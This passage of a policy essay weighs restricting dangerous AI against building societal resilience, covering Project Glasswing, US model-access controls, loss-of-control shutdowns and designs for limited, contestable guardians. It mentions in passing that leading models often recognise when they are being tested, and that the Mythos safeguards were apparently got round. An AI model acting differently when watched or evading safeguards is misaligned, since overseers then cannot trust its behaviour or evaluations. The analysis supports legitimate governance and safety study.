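The burden is most unequal when the survival of the species is the only aim. Humanity passes the one-survivor test even if 194 of 195 communities die. A refuge for 40,000 people would leave out 99.9995% of the world's population, and somebody would have to choose who went in. Emergency food is easier to justify because it could save most people alive at the time as well as the species.

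## Restricting dangerous AI or preparing society for its misuse

Governments already have to choose between control and resilience in their AI policies. They can try to keep the most dangerous models away from people who would misuse them, or they can strengthen the computers, laboratories and power grids that those people might attack. Most of this debate is about protecting society from AI, though AI also provides some of that protection.

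In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world over decades while people stay in control of it, and they worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI might do by itself. They extended the argument in a second essay for the institute in May 2026.

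### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which for AI could mean licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Their argument has five premises:

1. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.
2. Rivals and open models catch up with the best closed models within months.
3. A defence that relies on a single chokepoint is brittle.
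4. Defences spread across society work wherever the threat comes from.
5. Governments would need ever harsher measures to keep the restrictions working.

Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The restrictions were at least partly enforceable because uranium is hard to enrich. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and training gets cheaper as algorithms improve. If better algorithms made training five times cheaper each year, matching a $1 billion model would cost $40 million after two years, even if chips never got cheaper.

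The first premise is slightly too strong, because advanced chips are scarce. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, so export controls can slow a country's AI development. But chips mainly limit who can train a leading model. Once a developer publishes a model, other people need far fewer chips to run it.

The second premise depends on developers continuing to publish their models. The best open models are Chinese, so the American government cannot stop their release on its own. A worldwide agreement could lengthen the gap, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would take unprecedented cooperation.

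The third premise is an example of common-cause failure. A single leak, or a discovery that made training much cheaper, could defeat the restrictions everywhere at once. Restrictions would also leave fewer companies supplying AI, so a flaw in one model would affect more products. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example for the fourth premise is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal passwords. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a thief, but a good filter can block the phishing message whoever wrote it. Automated tools that find software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. They have mostly helped defenders, who can test their own systems more thoroughly than an outsider can.

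Teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines on the early internet before defences improved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI. They recommend using AI to test these organisations' systems and paying experts who report flaws. These defences apply wherever an attack comes from, but they can be too weak to stop it.

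According to the fifth premise, a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to control open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This history shows that governments can overestimate a danger, though it can't show that they are doing so with AI.

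### Extraordinary measures and neglected ones

Narayanan and Kapoor list three features that make an intervention extraordinary: restricting people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdening people who are not directly responsible for it, and bypassing normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification needs to be.

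They also try to explain why governments neglect resilience if it is so useful. Legislators have to vote for the money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, utilities and companies have to act. The American system gives many people a chance to block or delay this. By contrast, a president can restrict an AI company with a single order, and it is morally satisfying to put the burden on the companies that created the danger.

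This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case for resilience. If resilience requires a more capable government than the United States has, restrictions that the current government can carry out may protect people better for now.

### If AI is not normal

The American journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called the 2025 essay one of the wisest pieces he had read about AI, but asked what would follow if it was wrong. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they did not turn themselves into more advanced machines. He reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement starting by 2028.

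Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal and that the government may have to stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor object that he doesn't specify which restrictions he wants or where they would end. The complaint is fair, but his argument doesn't require a full list. If models can develop dangerous abilities that their makers did not expect, a government needs some way to delay a model's release while people find out what it can do.

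Other critics argue that the comparison with electricity doesn't hold for misuse, because factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so their argument about misuse depends on whether defences can keep up with attackers.

The 2025 essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. That prediction looks much less safe now, though it has not failed, because by summer 2026 the best bots matched professional forecasters on general questions. The essay also expected dangerous systems to be exposed in minor tasks before anyone trusted them with major ones, which is less reassuring now that leading models often recognise when they are being tested.

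Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting democratic institutions such as a free press
- building technical expertise in government and funding research on risks
- developing early-warning systems, defences against known dangers and protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth group includes promoting competition and open models. The paper admits that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but cautiously recommends them for now, as long as policymakers are ready to change course. Changing course may be impossible with open models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

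### Attacks that leave no time to adapt

A company can usually repair its computers after a cyberattack and learn from the experience, but an engineered virus might not leave time for this. Suppose it has infected 100 people when doctors notice it, and cases double every three days. If nothing slows it, about 100,000 people will have caught it after 30 days and about 100 million after 60. Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public. Wildavsky's preference for trial and error does not suit a danger that can spread this quickly.

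Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, as well as information, to make a biological weapon. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in safeguards by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

These measures are sensible, but most of them prevent an attack by controlling something scarce, so they are closer to nonproliferation than to recovery. The two sides therefore disagree less about biology than they seem to. Both would restrict access to dangerous materials, but they differ on whether to restrict the most capable models too. As long as some DNA suppliers don't screen their orders, withholding a model that gives detailed help could stop an attack that the other defences would miss.

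### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as air filters, secure software and tools for checking claims online. Bostrom's differential technological development has a similar aim, but Buterin also wants defences that don't put one authority in charge, such as an air filter that can protect a classroom without anyone having to watch the pupils.

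Buterin recognised that these defences might not arrive in time. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested an emergency measure in case milder ones, such as legal liability, were not enough. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI computers would need new authorisations every week from several international bodies. Each authorisation would apply to all the computers or none, so nobody could shut down only their rivals' machines.

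This would be a powerful form of control, but it would be meant to give people time to prepare. Its success would depend on how much they prepared in that time.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a much smaller delay in April 2026. It considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release, so it first gave the model to selected organisations to secure their software, in an effort called Project Glasswing. At the project's launch, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla soon reported that a new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found with the model.

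These figures show that defenders used the head start, but not how many attacks this prevented. In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It found that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Developers also have to fix the flaws that are found. When Anthropic announced the project, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes consistent patching as an unsolved problem, especially for volunteer-run software and poorly funded infrastructure.

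The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose a technology company repairs half of its remaining vulnerable machines each month, while a hospital takes six months to repair half of its own.

| Head start | Technology company: still vulnerable | Hospital: still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 89% |
| 2 months | 25% | 79% |
| 6 months | 1.6% | 50% |

The head start lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Narayanan and Kapoor call efforts like Glasswing important but insufficient. In this example, helping the hospital make repairs as quickly as the company does would achieve more than extending the delay from two months to six.

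### American controls on new models

The American government adopted a similar approach. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that the order President Trump signed on 2 June combined voluntary government access to models before release with stronger defences for government and infrastructure networks. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, access can last up to 30 days, and a group led by the National Security Agency designs the framework. The Treasury leads a clearing house to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

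The order therefore uses restriction to gain time for defence, but that time may be too short. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* notes that the fastest rulemaking response took about 60 days, twice the length of the access period.

The order expressly creates no power to require licences, but an analysis in Just Security argues that it builds what a licensing system would need, including a government test of when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the decision as arbitrary. The decision apparently came after Amazon reported a way round the safeguards, and no formal test or agreed threshold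 supported it. The withdrawal seems to meet all three of Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria for an extraordinary intervention.

OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. About two weeks later, the administration approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because other developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the order of events supports its argument. The paper accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to secret, unchecked power, which a president could use to give a favoured company or political party early access to a model.

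Adam Conner returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the online journal Lawfare. Outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information, according to the technology news site The Information.

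Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework does not cover open models, including Chinese ones. The government can therefore delay a closed American model, while an open model with similar abilities may appear a few months later without review. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise, though a delay of a few months can still help defenders who use the time.

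In a separate agreement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight for their own models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed in December. Each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent board committee should have met to review compliance by then. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. These commitments might make the models safer, but they don't help a hospital or power company defend itself.

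### Preparing for accidents and shutdowns

Countries may have an economic reason to invest in resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the RAND think tank, Jackson (2026) borrows Perrow's idea of normal accidents and expects frequent "normal AI accidents". AI agents have already leaked sensitive information and deleted companies' code. Jackson argues that countries should compete for the benefits of AI that remain after subtracting the damage it causes. In his illustration, a country that gets advanced AI later but suffers 5% less damage from it eventually overtakes the country that got it first.

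How long the rival takes to overtake the leader depends on how harmful AI is. Suppose the leader gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $95 billion to accidents and misuse. A rival that starts five years later and suffers 5% less damage will overtake it about ten years after the leader started. But if the leader loses only $20 billion a year, the rival will need about 400 years. Jackson's argument is persuasive mainly if the damage cancels most of the benefits. It also assumes that the leader can't use its early advantage to hold everyone else back.

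Preparing society could also help people regain control of an AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers emergencies in which governments might have to shut down computer networks or even power grids to stop an AI that is out of control. The shutdown itself could kill many people. Gruetzemacher recommends securing supplies of food and medicine and adding backup power, so that more people would survive a shutdown and officials would be more willing to order one.

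Suppose a shutdown would kill a million people without these preparations but 10,000 with them. Officials receive a warning that an AI will kill 100 million people unless they shut it down. Without the preparations, a shutdown would reduce expected deaths only if the warning has more than a 1% chance of being correct. With them, the threshold falls to 0.01%.

Gruetzemacher considers such preparations politically easier than slowing AI development. But they still need money and cooperation between many agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor think governments struggle to provide. A lower threshold would also lead to more shutdowns over false alarms, and each shutdown could kill thousands of people.

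## Limited control: who decides, and what can be undone

An official who shut down a country's power grid to stop a runaway AI could kill thousands of people by mistake. Their families would want to know who gave the official that authority, how anyone could have challenged the order, and whether voters could take the authority away. The same questions apply to any system strong enough to stop the worst acts. Even if such a system protects people well, it may have no right to rule them if nobody can refuse, correct or dismantle it.

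### Who may decide which risks to take

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small group should not define humanity's risks and then manage them for everyone else. They criticise the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider by far the most influential in the study of existential risk. It combines total utilitarianism, the view that there should be as much happiness in the universe as possible, whoever has it; transhumanism, the view that the chance to become more than human is valuable; and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now.

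Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They acknowledge that an unpopular view may be correct, but think it is risky to rely on one contested view when the whole species has to live with the results.

The definition of catastrophe affects what a guardian would do. Cremer and Kemp read Bostrom's definition as implying that a humanity that lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe. A guardian built on that definition might force new technology on people who were content without it.

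Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers and then keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This is weak evidence that the powers did harm, because a government may use more emergency powers when it is losing control of a disaster.

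Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to let ordinary citizens deliberate about which risks to take, and to require wide approval before governments adopt drastic policies. Voters are unlikely to accept plans that would sacrifice many of them. They also rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of individually more able people. That result depends on fairly restrictive conditions, so it can't show that a citizens' assembly would judge an unfamiliar technology correctly.

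Being right more often does not give anyone authority over others. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses what the philosopher David Estlund called the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of treating superior knowledge as authority. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that scored offenders' risk of reoffending, but the score could not determine the sentence. Judges also had to be warned about the program's limitations.

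Democratic approval is not enough. Voters who approved mass surveillance in a panic might regret it ten years later and would then need a way to end it.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why a well-behaved guardian could still make people unfree. He belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the tradition to AI, quotes his definition, under which one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other is in a position to make. They need not actually interfere. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit gave the Roman example of a slave with a kind and gentle master.

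The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having many open doors. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can close any of them. People may walk through whichever door they like, but only because the doorkeeper lets them. A guardian with total control would be the doorkeeper for everyone on Earth, even if it never closed a door without good reason.

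The natural reply is that people also have a claim to be protected. Anyone who could release a deadly virus without being stopped would also have power over everyone's life. If governments are too weak to prevent this, people avoid domination by the state but are left at the mercy of many individuals and small groups.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit explains that republicans have always wanted a state that protects people from enemies at home and abroad. But he calls the state a "two-edged sword", because without restraints it may be more dangerous than the enemies it guards against. The usual restraints include elections, limited terms of office, laws that also bind the lawmakers, and divided powers. Pettit argues that if citizens can force the state to serve their common interests, its laws limit their choices only in the way natural obstacles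 do.

Another philosopher, Thomas Simpson, objected in 2017 that nobody could be free in this sense, since a large enough group of citizens could always band together against any individual. This is a good objection to treating domination as all or nothing, but Pettit's definition allows for degrees. People are less at anyone's mercy if many others would have to conspire to misuse a power.

### A mandate limited to a few acts

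Companies make synthetic DNA to order for medical and agricultural research. Many already compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and have staff review anything suspicious. Suppose governments made this screening compulsory everywhere and gave AI the routine checks. The system could prevent an engineered pandemic, but whoever controlled it could also decide which scientists were able to work.

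One way to limit this power is to list the few acts the authority may stop and leave everything else to others. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors to chemical plants but has no authority over a country's elections or newspapers. Bostrom would confine preventive policing to acts that nearly everyone condemns. That test is not enough on its own, because 99% of people might condemn a harmless religious sect. The act should also be capable of killing a very large number of people.

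The mandate for DNA screening might therefore cover only orders that could help someone cause a pandemic. The authority could not refuse an order just because the research was controversial or might infringe a patent.

Mandates tend to grow, and Rost describes three ways this can happen:

- **Legislatures add tasks to an authority that has done well.** A parliament pleased with DNA screening might ask the same body to look for illegal drug production.
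- **The authority goes beyond its mandate in a crisis, and governments approve this afterwards.** During an outbreak, the screening body might start blocking laboratory equipment as well as DNA.
- **The boundary was unclear from the start.** Vaccine researchers need to study the same organisms that the screen is meant to keep from attackers.

Some expansion of a mandate is reasonable. In 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to let it identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, a change many governments considered overdue. But each extension can look reasonable even if the total would have alarmed the founders. Rost recommends making the mandate hard to amend, agreeing emergency rules beforehand and having an independent body settle disputes about the mandate's limits.

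That body's rulings would need to be binding. In the European Union, if enough national parliaments object that a proposed law should be left to individual countries, the European Commission must reconsider it. They first reached the threshold in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission could legally have continued, but it withdrew the proposal, saying that governments did not support it. A laboratory whose order was wrongly refused would need a court that could overturn the refusal.

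### Revealing only what a check needs

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, describe how an authority could check for danger without learning everything else about people. A system has structured transparency if it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and how they may use it. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside. By contrast, someone who shows a driving licence to prove their age also reveals their name and address.

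Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, which would apply to DNA orders as follows:

| Part | What it would mean for a DNA order |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The screening service compares the order with the list while both stay encrypted |
| Output privacy | The supplier learns whether to proceed but cannot work out what is on the list |
| Input verification | The customer proves that they work for an approved laboratory without revealing anything else |
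| Output verification | An auditor confirms that the service used the agreed list and ran the check correctly |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the list or open a customer's file unless several independent parties consent |

Parts of this already exist. SecureDNA, a free service run by a Swiss foundation, uses encryption to screen DNA orders without seeing their contents. For the last part, cryptographers can split control of the data among several organisations so that none of them can open a file alone. Trask and colleagues see this as an answer to the problem of who watches the watchers, because auditors can check data they cannot read.

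Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, propose something similar for watching small laboratories. A network of automatic monitors would show people nothing unless an event met clear criteria that everyone had agreed on beforehand. They describe an early attempt, Thinthread, which William Binney started at the US National Security Agency. It encrypted data about individuals, and officials could read the data only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. But good encryption does not help if the people in charge can replace it. The agency cancelled Thinthread shortly before the attacks of 2001 and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections.

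The list of dangerous sequences is also hard to check, because publishing it could help attackers. Most people would have to trust the panel that wrote it. If the panel added a harmless crop to protect a company from competition, encryption would enforce that decision as reliably as any other. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly private system can serve bad purposes, and that people should ask who its rules are ideal for.

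### Many overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which many overlapping authorities of different sizes make decisions independently. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police forces in American cities. Small and medium-sized forces usually handled patrols and investigations at least as well as large ones, while larger agencies were better placed to run crime laboratories. Residents could also compare their own force with neighbouring ones, which would be impossible if there were a single police force for the whole world.

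DNA screening could be organised similarly. Suppliers would check their own customers, several countries would license the suppliers, and two or more independent services would maintain the software and the lists. If one government tried to block a rival's medical research, the other authorities would notice and could refuse to cooperate.

The authorities must overlap, so that more than one checks each order. Suppose each screen misses 1% of dangerous orders, independently of the others. If 20 suppliers use one screen each, a buyer who tries all of them has an 18% chance of getting a dangerous order through. If two screens check every order at every supplier, the chance falls to 0.2%. Suppliers could reduce it further by warning each other about refusals. But each added screen also delays more harmless orders, and if both screens use the same faulty list, they will miss the same dangerous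 orders (a common-cause failure).

Polycentric governance is weakest against dangers such as engineered pandemics, where one gap can be enough to cause a disaster. Countries would need to agree on a minimum standard for DNA screening and refuse to trade with suppliers that ignored it. These measures would amount to a degree of central control.

### Powers that lapse

The Roman Republic sometimes gave one man, the dictator, almost unlimited authority in an emergency, but for no more than six months. He was supposed to preserve the constitution, not change it. Rost retells the story of Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. If a power lapses unless it is renewed, the people who want to keep it have to win a vote, rather than the people who want to end it.

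The time limit worked while ambitious Romans feared what others would do if they broke it. Sulla, who controlled an army, became dictator in 82 BC without a fixed term, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. An AI guardian strong enough to ignore its expiry date would be in Caesar's position, so a time limit on its power is useful only if somebody else can enforce it.

Renewal can also become routine. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent the next year. One of the others, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in June 2015 after years of renewals. Congress restored it the next day with a ban on bulk collection. The expiry date gave critics a chance to demand changes, but they could use it mainly because Edward Snowden had revealed the programme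 two years earlier. Regular review achieves little if the reviewers don't know how a power has been used.

Expiry dates are risky for DNA screening laws because the danger remains after the law lapses. Suppose parliaments have to renew the system every five years, and each time there is a 2% chance that it lapses because of an unrelated political quarrel. Over a century, the chance of at least one lapse is 33%. It would be safer to let only some of the powers expire. If parliaments failed to renew those powers, the AI could no longer refuse orders, and human reviewers would take over, checking orders against a smaller list.

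### Who can switch it off

Anything that lets people correct a protective system also lets them weaken it. Scientists need a way to remove harmless sequences from the list, but an attacker could try to use it to remove a dangerous one. If the only safeguard is an official who reviews each request, the attacker can try to bribe or deceive that official.

Requiring several parties to consent makes this harder but can prevent the system from acting. Suppose five organisations each hold a key to an emergency power, such as stopping all shipments of a certain kind. Each has a 5% chance of being corrupted and, separately, a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to act in a real emergency.

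| Keys needed | Chance that corrupt holders can misuse the power | Chance that a real emergency gets no response |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| All 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 41% |

Three keys out of five is a reasonable compromise in this example, but only if the organisations fail independently. If one government appoints all five directors, it may be able to corrupt them all at once.

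The number of keys needed to end the system is a separate choice. If any one of the five holders could switch off DNA screening, an attacker would have to corrupt only one, but if all five had to agree, a single holder who profited from screening could keep it going forever. The rules could depend on what someone wants to undo. A court could release one laboratory's order within days without changing the list for anyone else. Two key holders could suspend an emergency power immediately. Ending basic screening could require three keys and six months' notice, to give others time to object or build a replacement.

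The six months would be harmful if the screen was faulty and held up vaccine research. No rule can remove this tension completely, because the people who set it can't know in advance whether the system or its critics will be wrong. They can at least avoid letting the same people run the system, judge complaints about it and decide whether it continues.

### When overseers cannot follow the system

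These designs depend on the people holding the keys understanding what they are approving. That is realistic for DNA screening, since a biologist can check why the software flagged an order. Rost considers a much harder case, in which an AI far more capable than any human institution has authority over one limited domain. People can override it, they must regularly renew its authority, and local and national governments keep all their other powers. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job.

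Even so, the arrangement fails four of Rost's six tests for structural reasons. Citizens can't judge the AI's reasons, which undermines its legitimacy. They can't effectively contest its decisions, so it dominates them in Pettit's sense. Its mandate keeps growing because it outperforms everyone at almost every task. It is also a single point of failure. Whether it passes the other two tests, accountability and willingness to accept correction, depends largely on technical progress that nobody has yet made.

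Rost compares this with a central bank. Its governor may give obscure explanations, but legislators can still see whether prices are stable, question the governor and appoint someone else. The checks are partly independent, so one can work when another fails. With an AI that nobody understands, the checks fail together because they all depend on people being able to evaluate what it does.

People might fail to understand an AI because they lack the tools to read its internal workings, or because no human could follow its reasoning even with perfect tools. Researchers may eventually solve the first problem, and Rost accepts that the conclusions would be much less pessimistic if it were the only one. Having several AIs check one another might also help with the single point of failure. But if people can't follow an AI's reasoning, they have to judge it by its results, which for a guardian are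 mainly catastrophes that did not happen.

### Reform, reflection or leaving goals open

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that political philosophers had spent too long asking who should rule, and should ask how to organise institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage. He recommended piecemeal reform, tackling the worst evils one at a time, making changes small enough to undo and learning from mistakes. Governments could introduce DNA screening this way, starting with a few suppliers, counting false alarms and extending the system only if it worked. The approach is less suitable for a worldwide guardian, which might have to work the first time and might prevent anyone from undoing it.

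Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security and then begin a "long reflection", a patient discussion of its ultimate goals for the future. Nobody would have to settle deep moral questions in a hurry, and future generations would keep their options open.

Cremer and Kemp think this puts the steps in the wrong order. People can't identify every threat to humanity's potential until they have discussed what that potential is, and they can't avoid a dystopia until they agree on what makes a society one. Reducing risk also forces people to choose between values, as governments did when they restricted movement during the Covid-19 pandemic. Cremer and Kemp also ask who Ord means by "we" when he writes that "we" will have time to think once humanity is safe.

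Their objection is less serious when the aim is to prevent extinction, which they accept most people would want to avoid whatever else they value. It matters more if a guardian with total control provides the security, because its builders would have to make many moral choices before the reflection began. A long reflection would be of little use if the guardian then stopped people from acting on their conclusion.

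Peterson and colleagues doubt that anyone needs to choose a goal for humanity. They argue that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines that constantly make requests of one another. It has no single goal, but it tends to grow in directions that suit people, because they enter voluntary exchanges only when they expect to benefit. Peterson and colleagues doubt that any designed goal would clearly serve people better. They would give AI systems to many parties and strengthen the existing process rather than replace it.

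This is a good argument against trusting a few programmers to define happiness for everyone. It is less convincing as a description of how civilisation works, because voluntary exchanges can harm outsiders, for example through pollution. People also benefit from exchange partly because they have something to offer. Peterson and colleagues expect that human labour may have little or no value once AI surpasses people at every task, so they suggest giving everyone tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. That would be a deliberate decision about who gets what, which the existing process would not make by itself.

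They also accept the need for force. To defend against advanced weapons, they propose a network of machines that monitor one another and act at once against any that break the rules. The design would be public, and all sides would switch it on together. Once running, the network would effectively have a monopoly on force. Peterson and colleagues concede that the first country to be ready might attack before the others could join, and they see no simple answer.

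### Control by humanity as a whole

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes being able to change the goals later. This definition starts from what people want to achieve, whereas discussions of losing control to AI usually concern whether people can restrain a machine. An unalterable guardian might reliably provide food, health and peace, but people would lose control in this sense if they could no longer change its purpose.

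Humanity's goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another, and sometimes from treaties, rather than from a central authority. Chin and colleagues count the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals as an example of humanity exercising control. The ban didn't require anyone to watch everyone or hold final authority over everything.

They suggest that the slowness of such agreements may be an advantage, because it gives people time to see whether a new goal benefits them. This is plausible for goals but not for emergencies, since a virus can spread round the world before diplomats agree on a response. A screening authority could be allowed to stop a suspicious order within minutes, while changes to its mandate would still take years.

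The other safeguard they emphasise is variety, because societies that do things differently are less likely to fail together. AI may be reducing this variety. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies held 88% of the market for language models that other businesses build on. They recommend stricter duties for the largest AI companies, like those regulators impose on the largest banks.

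Chin and colleagues call total control an illusion, because every complex system sometimes fails. They would aim instead to keep failures recoverable. But some failures leave nobody to recover, and officials have to identify those in advance. The choice is fairly easy with DNA screening. The system should delay an order when in doubt, because a laboratory with a quick appeal can recover from a wrongful delay, but the world might not recover from an engineered pandemic. The choice is harder with a guardian that has total control, because a wrong decision to act could be as permanent as a wrong decision to wait.
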